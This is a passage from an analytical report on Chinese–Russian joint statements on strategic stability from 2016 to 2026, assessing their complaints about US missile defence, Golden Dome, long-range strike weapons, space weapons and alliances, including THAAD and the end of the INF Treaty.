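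The 2026 statement has new material on New START, which had expired that February without an American answer to Russia's offer to keep observing its limits informally, as Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. The presidents blamed the "irresponsible attitude" of the United States for the failure to keep those limits as voluntary restraints. News reports were slightly imprecise about this complaint. The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans* (2026), for example, describes it as a complaint that Washington hadn't worked on a replacement treaty. The two governments also state separate positions on this subject. China "appreciates" the Russian offer, and Russia "respects" China's position on three-way nuclear talks.

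The presidents also accuse the Japanese right of wanting nuclear weapons and ask the International Atomic Energy Agency to watch non-nuclear European countries whose governments have made "pro-nuclear" statements. They again name the United States freely.

### The four texts by theme

| Theme | June 2016 | June 2019 | May 2025 | May 2026 (passages on stability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | A state of international relations, with political and military rules | None; endorses the 2016 principles | None; refers to "previous joint documents" | None; reaffirms the 2025 positions |
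| Missile defence | Strategic defences worldwide; Aegis Ashore; THAAD | US exit from the ABM Treaty; US defences abroad and in space | Golden Dome; US rejection of the offence–defence link | As in 2025 |
| Strike weapons | Prompt Global Strike and other long-range precision weapons | US exit from the INF Treaty | Missiles based abroad; allies' own missiles; first strike followed by interception | Missiles based abroad; pre-emptive strikes |
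| Space | Treaty based on the PPWT; pledge not to place weapons first | Same proposals; US blocking of a UN expert report | Same proposals; orbital interceptors; commercial satellites | Same proposals; appeal to the Outer Space Treaty and a 2024 UN expert report |
| Alliances | A rule against threatening new or larger alliances | Nuclear sharing only | First danger listed; nuclear sharing; extended nuclear deterrence; AUKUS | As in 2025, without AUKUS; adds Japan and "pro-nuclear" Europeans |
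| Test ban | None | Strong support; criticism of the US | None | None |
| New technology | None | Call for UN study and possible legal rules | Cooperation on military AI | Cooperation on military and civilian AI |
| Remedies | Minimum forces, dialogue, space treaty | Restore the INF Treaty, keep the Iran deal, bring the test ban into force | Remove "root causes" of conflict, respect core interests, space treaty | US restraint after New START, an end to nuclear sharing, space treaty |

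The statements changed least on space. In each one, the two governments propose a treaty based on their own draft, along with a weaker pledge not to be the first to place weapons in orbit. In 2019 the presidents regretted that the United States had blocked a UN expert group's report on the subject, but by 2026 they could build on a report that a later group had adopted by consensus.

### What dropped out

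The clearest omission from the May 2025 statement is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. In 2019 Xi and Putin "strongly" supported the treaty and criticised the United States for refusing to ratify it. Russia revoked its own ratification in November 2023. The 2025 statement does cover the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the conventions against biological and chemical weapons, and it includes a Chinese promise to support Russia's candidacy for a seat on the executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

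The 2025 statement also drops any mention of New START, whose operation Russia suspended in February 2023, and the demand that nuclear powers bring home weapons based abroad. It no longer calls on nuclear powers to reduce the role of nuclear weapons in their security policies, as the two governments had done in 2019 and again in February 2022. In November 2024, Putin had approved a doctrine that widened the circumstances in which Russia might use nuclear weapons.

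The governments have given no reasons for these changes. A more innocent explanation is that the 2025 statement is less concerned with treaties in general. It doesn't name the ABM or INF treaties either, although it still criticizes the kinds of weapon those treaties restricted. It also omits the Iran agreement, perhaps because the UN resolution endorsing that agreement was due to expire that October.

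Still, a change of emphasis does not easily explain the pattern. The remaining treaties are ones Russia still belonged to, and the missing commitments include several that its recent conduct had made embarrassing. New START then reappeared in 2026, after Russia had offered to keep observing its limits. Most likely, the drafters accuse the United States of breaking a rule as long as neither China nor Russia has openly broken it.

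China went along with this even though it somewhat weakened its own position. In 2019 Zhang had listed the test-ban treaty among the agreements that the two countries would safeguard and strengthen. By 2026 the subject had become uncomfortable for China as well, because American officials were alleging that it had resumed nuclear testing. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officials met quietly that year to discuss the allegation.

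### A broader concept or a longer list?

The list of topics grew, and by 2025 it included export controls, commercial satellites and the chemical weapons that Japan had abandoned in China during the Second World War. The governments don't explain how the abandoned weapons could make nuclear war or an arms race more likely. They seem to have used the statements to record shared positions on arms and disarmament, whether or not these had much to do with strategic stability.

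The concept did not become broader, and it would be hard to extend the 2016 definition further. The later texts endorse that definition less and less directly. In 2019 the presidents cited the 2016 statement by name, in 2025 the governments mentioned only "previous joint documents", and in 2026 the presidents referred back to 2025. The 2026 statement contains angry complaints about political conduct, including the killing of a country's leaders under cover of negotiations and the forcible trial of a head of state. But the presidents present these acts as violations of the UN Charter and international law, and they don't connect them with strategic stability. Jiang and Putin had taken much the same approach in 2000.

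The concept became narrower in one respect. The 2016 rules applied to all states, while in 2025 the main actors are nuclear-weapon states and the main danger is that one of them might lose its ability to retaliate against another. As Yamaguchi notes, second-strike capability had always been central to China's nuclear strategy, so the wider definition never meant that Beijing had lost interest in it. Most of the 2025 reasoning about weapons resembles that of the 1990 US–Soviet statement.

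The 2025 statement returns only partly to the narrow concept. The governments discuss alliances before missiles and describe arms control as only "one of the elements" of keeping the world stable. They want nuclear powers to remove the "root causes" of their conflicts, and they rank this above attempts to "manage" confrontation. They add that joint efforts to reduce strategic risks can't last unless the participants stop encroaching on each other's "core interests", a term they leave undefined.

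In 2016 the broad concept was a definition that other governments could ignore. With this last demand, it had become something close to a condition for cooperation on nuclear risks by 2025. The narrow concept would support putting that cooperation first, since hostile governments most need arrangements that keep a crisis from turning into a nuclear war.

Six months after the Beijing summit, Xi and Putin signed a text on strategic stability that set no such condition. Meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they and President Donald Trump committed themselves to "maintaining strategic stability and international security". The declaration, published in full as China Military's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four short points. The first three concern UN reform, petroleum products and the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the presidents reaffirm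 that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and they promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The declaration does not mention missile defence, weapons in space or alliances. Although Xi and Putin had accused Golden Dome in May of doing significant damage to strategic stability, they could join its chief sponsor in promising to maintain that stability because none of the three had to specify what it required.

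## Are the complaints about missile defence, long-range strike and space weapons sound?

In 2025 China and Russia accused the United States of preparing to destroy most of an opponent's nuclear weapons and then intercept the few launched in retaliation. The reasoning behind this fear is sound, and it should worry China much more than Russia. But the interceptors that protect the American homeland today have a poor test record, and Golden Dome's orbital interceptors have not been flight-tested yet. The two governments have a weaker case on space weapons, mainly because the treaty they propose would let them keep the anti-satellite missiles they have already tested.

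### How a strike and a shield work together

An attacker would begin with targets whose positions it knows, such as missile silos, submarines in port, early-warning radars and command posts. It would also hunt for mobile launchers, which are harder to hit. Precise conventional missiles could destroy some of these targets, freeing nuclear warheads for others, and a president might be more willing to use them because they would kill far fewer people. But a conventional warhead has to land almost on top of a silo to disable the missile inside, and cruise missiles can take hours to arrive, which gives the country under attack time to notice them. This may be why the two governments, in a passage that Liang quotes, also raised the possibility of "a combination of nuclear and non-nuclear weapon systems".

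The surviving missiles then have to get past the interceptors. A simple formula gives the result:

*warheads arriving = warheads owned × share surviving − interceptors ÷ shots per warhead*

If the answer is below zero, no warheads arrive. The figures in the table are illustrative and assume that the country that struck first fires four interceptors at each incoming warhead and that every set of four succeeds.

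| Warheads owned | Share surviving | Interceptors | Warheads arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100% (no first strike) | 200 | 250 |
| 300 | 10% | 44 | 19 |
| 300 | 10% | 200 | 0 |
| 1,500 | 20% | 200 | 250 |

In the earlier example of a country with 300 missiles, interceptors that can stop only a sixth of a full attack can stop all of a retaliation weakened by a first strike. With the 44 interceptors the United States has now, 19 warheads would get through. Against a country with 1,500 warheads, 200 interceptors make little difference even after a very successful first strike. To stop every surviving warhead, the attacker would need 120 interceptors against the smaller arsenal and 1,200 against the larger one.

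The smaller country has two obvious ways to respond to the 200 interceptors. It could expand its arsenal from 300 to 690 warheads, so that 19 would again get through, or keep its 300 and hide more of them, raising the share that survives from 10 to 23 per cent. Hiding more warheads is better for both sides because it also reduces the temptation to fire early. If the country builds more instead, it must add ten warheads for every four extra interceptors.

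In *Calculus on Missile Defence and Hypersonic Glide*, a pair of essays written soon after the 2016 statement, Zhao and Saalman report that Chinese and Russian analysts start from this scenario of a disarming strike followed by interception. Reassuring the two countries is harder because both border North Korea, so an American system that can stop North Korean missiles could also engage some of theirs. Zhao and Saalman found China more concerned than Russia because its arsenal is much smaller.

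There is also evidence that China's ability to retaliate was doubtful even before interceptors were added. Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, modelled nuclear exchanges between China and the Soviet Union in 1984 and between China and the United States in 2000 and 2010, and found Chinese retaliation "far from assured". Wu concluded that China's standard for effective deterrence is very low. Chinese leaders apparently thought that the mere possibility of losing a city or two would deter an attacker. Interceptors able to stop a handful of missiles threaten the small chance of retaliation that such a policy relies on. But China lived with this uncertainty for decades without being attacked, so a weak second strike does not by itself make war likely.

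American scholars have treated the Chinese worry as a real policy question. Glaser and Fetter (2016) examined whether the United States should preserve its "damage-limitation capability" against China, the ability to reduce the harm from a Chinese attack, chiefly by destroying China's weapons first. They quoted a Chinese complaint that something must be badly wrong if Washington can't say whether it accepts mutual vulnerability. Cunningham and Fravel (2015), in *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, wrote that American weapons may put strong pressure on China to enlarge its forces or adopt a riskier posture, such as launching on warning of an attack.

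The complaint about long-range conventional weapons is weaker on its own. Prompt Global Strike never produced a weapon with global range. An early plan was to put conventional warheads on submarine-launched Trident missiles, but Congress largely refused to fund it, partly because Russia might have mistaken such a missile for a nuclear one. The US Army and Navy have since developed a shared hypersonic glide weapon with a range of around 3,000 kilometres. From ships or allied bases, it could reach many targets in China and western Russia, including command posts and radars. But the missiles are expensive, and destroying hundreds of silos would take a very large number of them.

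Zhao and Saalman found that Chinese and Russian writers make the worst-case assumption that Prompt Global Strike is inherently pre-emptive. The presidents' more cautious wording of 2016 still seems about right. The weapons matter most if the United States can also track mobile launchers and intercept the missiles that survive a strike.

### How well the interceptors work

The example assumed that interceptors never miss. The real system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, has 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California. *Defending the United States* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2022) describes it as the only deployed system devoted to defending the American homeland. Each interceptor carries a small vehicle into space, where it is meant to destroy a warhead by colliding with it.

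The most thorough public assessment is the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), written by physicists and engineers. It reports 11 successful intercepts in 20 tests since 1999. To compensate for failures, operators would fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be a warhead. If each shot had an independent 55 per cent chance of success, four shots would have about a 96 per cent chance of stopping a warhead. Against 30 surviving warheads, 120 interceptors would let through about one on average and have a little under a 30 per cent chance of stopping them all.

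Even these odds are too optimistic. The physicists point out that crews followed scripts, that only two tests used targets imitating warheads from intercontinental-range missiles, and that organisers timed every successful test so that sunlight lit up the target. No test has involved several attacking missiles at once. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. Firing more interceptors doesn't help if they all share a design flaw or if none of them can pick out the warhead.

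The hardest problem for missile defence is telling warheads from decoys. There is no air resistance in space, so a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The attacker can put the warhead inside one balloon and release empty ones with it. Suppose each of the 30 surviving warheads in the example travels with one convincing decoy. The 200 interceptors can engage 50 of the 60 objects, so on average five warheads get through where none did before. With nine decoys each, 25 get through. As of 2021, no test had included complex countermeasures. When testers used decoys, they made them much brighter or dimmer than the target and gave the interceptor information in advance about what to look for.

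The physicists expect the system's capabilities against North Korea to remain low for 15 years. They did not study defence against Russia or China, which they thought likely to be much harder. The United States plans to deploy 21 new interceptors, each carrying several kill vehicles, from about 2028. *Missile Defense* (2024), a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), found that the Missile Defense Agency had not addressed significant risks in developing the new interceptor and was testing it in simulations that don't fully represent how it will be used.

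American missile defences therefore could not reliably stop a retaliatory strike by China or Russia today. An American president who knew the test record would be reckless to start a nuclear war in the hope of stopping the last 30 warheads, since a single one could kill a million people. Missile defence probably has little effect on first-strike stability for now.

Missile defence has a larger effect on arms-race stability. Chinese planners can't assume that American engineers will keep failing to make it work, and new missiles and submarines take years to build, so the cautious course is to start early. The American Physical Society's group argues that a defence against nuclear missiles protects a country decisively only when it is nearly perfect, but affects the arms race at once. American missile defence can therefore work poorly and still give China a reason to build more warheads.

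### Golden Dome

On 27 January 2025, President Trump ordered the programme that became Golden Dome. Two provisions of his order support China and Russia's complaint better than the language about peer adversaries that they quoted that May. Trump asked for ways to defeat missile attacks before launch, and for defences placed to stop a "countervalue" attack, meaning one on cities. A country that had lost most of its forces would probably retaliate this way. In their 2026 statement, quoted in The Standard, the Chinese and Russian presidents did object to the plan to destroy missiles "before they are launched". But the order doesn't call for a first strike, and trying to destroy missiles that an enemy is about to fire is different from an unprovoked attack.

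The programme's initial aim has since narrowed. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), General Michael Guetlein, who runs it, said in September 2026 that the priority was defending against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack". A decapitation attack is a surprise strike on a country's leaders. The Pentagon wants to finish this stage by 2028, mostly by connecting existing systems, and to add newer technology such as directed-energy weapons by 2035.

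This should reassure Russia more than China. A system that can stop a small decapitation attack may also be able to stop a retaliation by the few warheads that survive a first strike.

The most contentious part of Golden Dome is its interceptors in orbit, which would try to hit missiles in the boost phase, the few minutes when their engines are burning. A missile is then easy to see and hasn't yet released its decoys. But a satellite in low orbit can't stay over a missile field, so others have to take its place in turn, and at any moment nearly all the interceptors are too far away to be of use.

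Space-based interceptors also have very little time to reach a missile while its engines are burning. *Space-based Missile Defense* (Wright, 2026) works through the timing for a solid-fuelled missile that burns for 180 seconds. Satellites need about 30 seconds to detect the launch and another 15 to estimate where the missile is going. If commanders take 30 seconds to decide, the interceptor leaves at 75 seconds. It has to hit the missile at least five seconds before the engines stop, so it has 100 seconds to get there.

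Wright applied these limits to Brilliant Swarms, a proposal by the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton for about 2,000 satellites weighing 40 to 80 kilograms each. With the satellites in groups of five, each group would have to cover everything within 950 kilometres. At the acceleration Wright assumes, an interceptor can't travel that far in 100 seconds. It could if commanders gave up their 30 seconds, but the satellite would have to weigh nearly 20 tonnes. Spacing the satellites evenly reduces the weight to between about 0.9 and 2.5 tonnes, still far more than the company proposed. In many places only one interceptor would then be within reach, so an opponent could get a missile through by launching two together.

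The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May 2026 that a system broadly matching Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that the CBO assumed 7,800 interceptors in orbit, costing $743 billion, which could engage ten missiles at a time with two shots at each. Drag from the upper atmosphere would bring each satellite down after about five years, so the United States would need some 30,000 over the two decades. The CBO concluded that Russia or China could overwhelm the system with its present forces.

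In the example, this orbital layer would add little against a weakened retaliation. Suppose the 30 surviving warheads are on 30 separate missiles, all launched together. The satellites stop ten, the 44 ground-based interceptors stop 11 more, and nine arrive, compared with 19 without the satellites. That result again assumes perfect interceptors and no decoys. The opponent could also use cheap ground-based missiles to destroy the satellites due to pass overhead, if those missiles had survived the first strike.

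Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026) reach a similar judgement with a different model in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*. They calculate that an orbital defence would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, depending largely on how long the opposing missiles burn, and they think Russia and China could easily acquire effective countermeasures. One is to shorten the burn time. Wright cites Defense Department studies showing that designers could build long-range missiles that burn out in under a minute, which would leave almost no time to intercept them.

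Guetlein puts the programme's cost at $185 billion over ten years. According to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026), he told lawmakers that outside groups reach their large numbers by multiplying the cost of older systems. He may be right, but outsiders cannot check because the Pentagon has refused the CBO's requests for briefings. The $185 billion and $1.2 trillion figures also cover different periods. The CBO suggested that the Pentagon may be planning a smaller system than the order describes, paying for parts of it from other budgets, or both. If the system is smaller, Beijing and Moscow have less to fear from it than from the one the order describes.

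Golden Dome has made modest progress so far. Twelve contractors had passed ground tests of components by August 2026, and flight tests of the orbital interceptors are due to start in 2027. Funding is uncertain. *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that in November a Republican-led Senate committee proposed deep cuts to the request and warned that relying on a special budget procedure "threatens" the programme. The programme's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, replied that work was continuing with funds already committed (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026).

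The claim that Golden Dome threatens Russia's ability to retaliate looks exaggerated for the foreseeable future. The same claim about China is premature but reasonable, particularly because no treaty now limits how large the system could become.

### Aegis Ashore and THAAD

The two regional systems that the presidents criticised in 2016 raise smaller issues. Zhao and Saalman note that Chinese and Russian analysts do not distinguish between regional and national missile defence. The analysts are sometimes right not to, depending on the system and where it is deployed.

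The United States built the Aegis Ashore sites in Romania and Poland to intercept missiles from the Middle East. Russian missiles bound for America would mostly fly north over the Arctic, and interceptors in Romania are too slow to catch them. The interceptor itself is a better reason for concern, because in November 2020 an American ship used the newest version to destroy a target imitating an intercontinental missile. Ships could carry it to waters near the United States, and the Missile Defense Agency proposed that year to use it as a second layer of homeland defence. The Biden administration's 2022 review of missile defence did not take up the idea, but the Congressional Budget Office included a similar layer in its version of Golden Dome.

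Russia also objects that the launchers at these sites resemble those from which American ships fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. Washington says the land version lacks the equipment to fire them. Inspectors could settle this dispute. In early 2022 the United States offered to let Russia inspect the two sites in return for similar access to two Russian missile bases, but Russia invaded Ukraine a few weeks later and the inspections never took place.

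The THAAD interceptors in South Korea can't stop missiles headed for the United States, and Chinese analysts worry more about the system's radar. In its longer-range mode, the radar could track some Chinese missiles early in flight, detect them releasing decoys and pass the information to the interceptors in Alaska. The objection has some technical basis, because decoys are the cheapest way to defeat those interceptors. But the United States already had two radars of the same type in Japan and says it runs the South Korean one in a shorter-range mode, so the extra harm to China's deterrent is probably small.

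### The American reply

American officials long answered that homeland defence was not meant for Russia or China. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026) explains that the United States kept few interceptors because it designed them for states such as North Korea and Iran. The Atlantic Council's *First We Will Defend the Homeland* (2025) quotes the 2022 review, which relied on "strategic deterrence" against Russian and Chinese missiles. Trachtenberg's *Defending America* (2025) notes that this policy had changed little since the United States left the ABM Treaty. The Obama administration, for example, gave up defences against Russia and China because it believed both would become more cooperative.

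This answer was good for Russia, and fairly good for China while the United States had only 44 unreliable interceptors. But it depended on continued American restraint, which no agreement required. Later in 2016, Congress removed the word "limited" from its description of the attacks that homeland defence should stop. Trump openly abandoned the old policy in his 2025 order. The Chinese and Russian presidents were wrong in 2016 about what the existing interceptors could do, but they correctly suspected that the United States would go further.

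A newer argument for Golden Dome concerns conventional missiles. The defence analyst Tom Karako told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that long-range missiles used to carry only nuclear warheads, so firing them invited nuclear retaliation. An enemy could now do strategic damage to the United States with conventional missiles and might not provoke a nuclear response, and Golden Dome is partly meant to prevent this. China and Russia make nearly the same complaint about American conventional missiles, and their worry is reasonable if the American one is.

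The Americans also reply that China and Russia build the kinds of weapon they condemn. The charge has limited force on missile defence. Russia has interceptors around Moscow that could stop a limited number of long-range missiles, and China has tested an interceptor against an intermediate-range target, but Liang notes that neither country has announced plans for a large national shield.

The charge is stronger for strike weapons. In 2018 Putin presented several new systems as answers to American missile defence, including a hypersonic glider, a nuclear-powered torpedo and Sarmat, a large missile that could attack over either pole. In 2021 China launched an object that reportedly circled the Earth and released a glider towards a target on the ground.

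*Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (Wright and Fetter, 2026) analyses weapons that enter orbit and come down before completing a full circuit. The Soviet Union declared one operational in 1968 and began to dismantle it in 1982, partly because the ABM Treaty had removed much of the need for it. Such a weapon can fly at a height of about 120 kilometres, where the sensors on current American homeland interceptors don't work, but it carries only a third to a half of the payload the same missile could otherwise deliver.

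A larger American defence makes orbital weapons more attractive. If the country with 300 warheads converted its whole force to them and could carry only a third as many warheads, it would have 100, of which ten would survive and all ten would arrive. Ordinary missiles would get 19 warheads through against 44 interceptors but none against 200. The country would therefore do better with ordinary missiles against the smaller defence and clearly better with orbital weapons against the larger one.

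Wright and Fetter argue that orbital weapons could improve stability if they make retaliation more certain. The danger is that they could also be used for a surprise attack on American leaders. If Russia or China could disguise the weapons as satellites, those leaders might have only a few minutes' warning. Five to ten warheads might be enough to attack the White House, the Pentagon and the main command aircraft. Wright and Fetter think an attacker would try this only if it believed nuclear war was coming anyway, but fear of such an attack could push the United States to leave itself less time for decisions in a crisis.

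Some Russian and Chinese weapons fail the test that the two countries applied to American ones in 2025, because they could be used in a first strike whatever their owners intend. This history can also plausibly be read as an arms race. The United States expanded its missile defences, Russia and China developed weapons to get round them, and the first stage of Golden Dome is now meant to protect American leaders from a sudden attack that some of those weapons could make easier.

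### Weapons in space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans states from putting nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. It doesn't ban conventional weapons in orbit, and since the ABM Treaty ended, no treaty has specifically prohibited interceptors there. China and Russia proposed to close this gap with their draft treaty, the PPWT.

Under the draft's two main rules, the parties would not place any weapon in outer space, and they would not threaten or use force against one another's space objects. The draft defines a weapon as a device built or converted to damage or disrupt things in space, in the air or on the ground. It would clearly ban Golden Dome's orbital interceptors. It would apparently also ban fractional orbital weapons, because a device counts as placed in space even if it follows only part of an orbit.

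The United States rejected both the 2008 and the 2014 versions. It had two main objections:

- The draft contains no way to verify compliance. Its authors left inspections to a possible later protocol.
- It allows states to develop, test and stockpile anti-satellite missiles based on the ground, and bans only their use against another party's satellites.

China and Russia answered that governments could agree on the political commitment first and work out verification later, when the technology and money were available. They argued that a ban on possessing ground-based anti-satellite weapons would be impossible to verify because many missiles and interceptors can also hit satellites. This is largely true, as the United States showed in 2008 when it destroyed one of its own failing satellites with a modified missile-defence interceptor.

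The draft faces the same difficulty in orbit, where a satellite that can grab another may be there to repair, remove or attack it. TWZ reports that the head of the US Space Force, General Chance Saltzman, said that adversaries had "already put interceptors in space". A spokesperson later explained that he meant anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground and the air, and craft such as China's SJ-21, which has a grappling arm. Saltzman's claim was misleading, but it shows how hard it would be to agree on what counts as a weapon. Wright and Fetter write that even for nuclear warheads, no technical means yet exists to tell whether a satellite carries one, although researchers have proposed some.

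The gap on ground-based weapons also suits China and Russia, because cheap ground-based missiles are one of the best ways to counter interceptors in orbit. Under the PPWT, the United States would give up its orbital interceptors, while China and Russia would keep the missiles they would have used against them. The draft is not wholly one-sided, since the United States would also keep its ground- and sea-based interceptors, but it would restrict American plans far more than Chinese or Russian ones.

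China and Russia have both tested anti-satellite weapons. In January 2007 China destroyed one of its old weather satellites with a missile, creating more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. In November 2021 Russia did the same to a defunct Soviet satellite, producing more than 1,500 pieces, and the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to take shelter. The United States and India have also destroyed their own satellites.

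Russia has also carried out suspicious tests in orbit. In July 2020 one of its satellites released an object at high speed, which the American and British governments described as a weapon test. Russia denied that it was one. Russia had promised in 2004 not to be the first to place weapons in space, but this episode suggests that the promise can settle little when governments disagree about what counts as a weapon.

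A ban on destructive tests would be easier to verify, because radar can detect the debris. In April 2022 the United States promised to stop testing missiles that destroy satellites, and that December the UN General Assembly voted 155 to nine to call on other countries to do the same. China and Russia voted against, objecting correctly that the measure would leave countries free to develop anti-satellite weapons and put other weapons in orbit. But the measure would have stopped the tests that do the most lasting damage, and China and Russia could have supported it while still asking for more.

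The sharpest test of the two governments' position began in February 2024, when American officials said that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon with a nuclear device on board. Its explosion could disable large numbers of satellites, whoever owned them. Putin said that Russia opposed putting nuclear weapons in space. The United States and Japan then drafted a Security Council resolution that affirmed the existing ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit and urged countries not to develop weapons for that purpose.

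China and Russia first proposed an amendment to extend the draft resolution to all weapons in space, but it received only seven of the nine votes it needed. On 24 April, 13 of the Council's 15 members voted for the original draft, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Russia's representative called the resolution a political ploy and said that a text on nuclear weapons alone was too narrow. China made the same case for a wider ban. This argument explains why Russia wanted a broader text, but it is a poor reason for blocking a rule that Russia said it already followed. In May 2026 the two presidents jointly appealed to the Outer Space Treaty, whose ban on nuclear weapons in orbit the vetoed resolution would have reaffirmed.

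## Why do the statements treat US alliances as a threat to stability?

Most of the weapons that China and Russia complain about would worry them less if the United States could base them only on its own territory. US allies provide sites for missiles, interceptors and radars close to China and Russia, which can shift the nuclear balance even without more warheads. The argument is sound for some deployments, but the two governments extend it from particular weapons to alliances in general. Russia has meanwhile based nuclear-capable missiles in Belarus, its own ally.

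### How an ally's territory changes the balance

In the 2025 statement, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the two governments describe allied territory as a "foothold" for weapons that can carry out "decapitating and disarming strikes" and also help to intercept missiles. Shorter flight times are central to this argument. A ballistic missile takes about 30 minutes to reach China or Russia from the American Midwest, but less than 15 from 2,000 kilometres away.

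Suppose the country with 300 missiles keeps 240 in silos that the attacker can destroy and 60 on trucks that need 20 minutes' warning to leave their garrisons and scatter. All 60 trucks escape an attack from across the ocean, but none escape one from a neighbour's territory, because those missiles arrive in less than 20 minutes. The attacker can therefore eliminate the country's ability to retaliate just by moving some of its own missiles closer.

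The two governments also object to weapons that American allies own. They quote three phrases without attributing them. "Kill chain" is South Korea's name for its plan to destroy North Korean missiles before launch, "counterstrike capabilities" comes from Japan's security strategy of December 2022, and "deep precision strikes" is a common term in European defence planning. China and Russia fear that the allies would fire these conventional missiles as part of an American attack.

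American history gives the argument some support. In 1962 the United States came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, although Cuba had agreed to host them. President Kennedy ended the crisis partly by secretly promising to remove American missiles from Turkey.

American submarines can already launch ballistic missiles from nearby seas, so a land base shortens the minimum warning by less than the example suggests. The country can also keep some of its trucks dispersed in peacetime. The argument concerns what allies host rather than the alliances themselves. Norway, for example, joined NATO in 1949 while bordering the Soviet Union, but it refused to host foreign bases in peacetime and later refused nuclear weapons as well.

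### Equal and indivisible security

The principle that China and Russia cite against these deployments comes from European documents that the United States also signed. In the Charter of Paris of November 1990, 34 governments declared that security was indivisible, meaning that each state's security was tied to that of all the others. At Budapest in 1994, the participating states of the same European security body promised not to strengthen their own security at the expense of others. They repeated the promise in the Charter for European Security, signed in Istanbul in 1999, but in the same paragraph they affirmed each state's right "to choose or change its security arrangements", including alliances.

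Russia has relied on the promise by OSCE states not to strengthen their own security at the expense of others, while Western governments have relied on each state's right to choose its alliances. On 17 December 2021, as its troops gathered near Ukraine, Russia published two draft treaties, one with the United States and one with NATO. The draft with the United States was based on "indivisible, equal and undiminished security". Under the two drafts, NATO would admit no new members, and the countries that were already members in May 1997 would withdraw the forces they had sent to eastern Europe since then. The United States and Russia would also bring home any nuclear weapons they had based abroad.

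The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, then wrote to Western governments asking how they reconciled NATO's growth with the 1999 promise. The governments refused to rule out new members, but the United States offered to discuss a mutual commitment not to put offensive ground-launched missiles in Ukraine, which would have met the part of Russia's complaint about weapons.

China supported the Russian proposals in the joint statement of 4 February 2022. On 21 April, two months after Russia invaded Ukraine, Xi announced the Global Security Initiative, a set of general commitments that includes indivisible security and respect for every country's sovereignty and territorial integrity, a principle Russia was violating at the time. Xi didn't include the right to choose alliances, and he spoke against "bloc confrontation".

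The European principle had thus become global and lost its balancing clause. In May 2026 Xi and Putin agreed to explore links between the Chinese initiative and a Russian plan for a "Eurasian security architecture", according to Friends of Socialist China's translation. CNA's *China, Russia slam 'destructive external interference' in Eurasia* (2026) reported that in October the two governments described outside interference as the main threat to the region's stability.

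The two halves of the 1999 paragraph are easier to reconcile than this history suggests, because a state can be free to join an alliance while its new allies accept limits on what they station on its territory. NATO accepted roughly this kind of limit in its 1997 Founding Act with Russia, which said it had "no intention, no plan and no reason" to put nuclear weapons in the new member states.

### South Korea and THAAD

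On 8 July 2016, 13 days after Xi and Putin signed their first statement, the United States and South Korea announced that they would deploy a THAAD battery. North Korea had tested a nuclear device in January and launched a long-range rocket in February. China objected mainly to the radar, which could track some Chinese missiles. Critics also noted that the site, in the southern county of Seongju, was too far from Seoul to protect it. But the battery could protect ports and bases that American reinforcements would use in a war with the North, so its location is weak evidence that China was the real target.

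China directed its retaliation at South Korea. It never announced sanctions, but its authorities closed most of the supermarkets in China owned by Lotte, the South Korean company that had given up a golf course for the battery. The official reason was fire safety. Chinese travel agencies stopped selling group tours to South Korea, and the number of Chinese visitors fell from about 8 million in 2016 to just over 4 million in 2017. South Korean pop concerts and television dramas largely disappeared from China.

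China's pressure on South Korea partly worked. In October 2017 the South Korean foreign minister, Kang Kyung-wha, told parliament that the government was not considering more THAAD batteries, would not join the American missile defence network, and would not turn cooperation with the United States and Japan into a military alliance. China began to relax its measures, though the existing battery stayed in place. Chinese officials later treated these positions as commitments, but the South Korean government that took office in 2022 said they were not binding.

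This campaign is hard to reconcile with what China had just signed. In their June 2016 definition of strategic stability, Xi and Putin asked states to stay out of one another's politics, and their foreign ministers condemned "unilateral sanctions" the same day. China then punished a private company to change a neighbour's defence policy. Its concern about the radar may well have been sincere, but it showed little interest in the technical briefings on the system that American officials had offered.

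### After the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a cruise missile that the INF Treaty prohibited. Russia said the missile, the 9M729, could fly only 480 kilometres, just under the treaty's limit. NATO's foreign ministers backed the American finding in December 2018, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019. In October 2025 Ukrainian officials said Russia had been firing the 9M729 at their country and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If they are right, the treaty did prohibit the missile, as the United States had said.

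China was the other reason the United States left the INF Treaty. The treaty had never applied to China, which the US Defense Department estimated in 2024 had about 1,800 ballistic missiles with ranges between 1,000 and 5,500 kilometres. Many of them can reach American bases in Japan, and some can reach Guam.

In March 2023 Xi and Putin objected to American plans to base missiles of this class in Europe and the Asia-Pacific and to transfer them to allies (Dai and Nebenzia, 2023, *Letter dated 28 March 2023 from the representatives of China*). In April 2024 the US Army took a Typhon missile launcher to the northern Philippines for an exercise and then left it there. That July the United States and Germany announced that American long-range missiles, including hypersonic ones under development, would be deployed periodically in Germany from 2026. The army also took a Typhon launcher to Japan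 for an exercise in September 2025.

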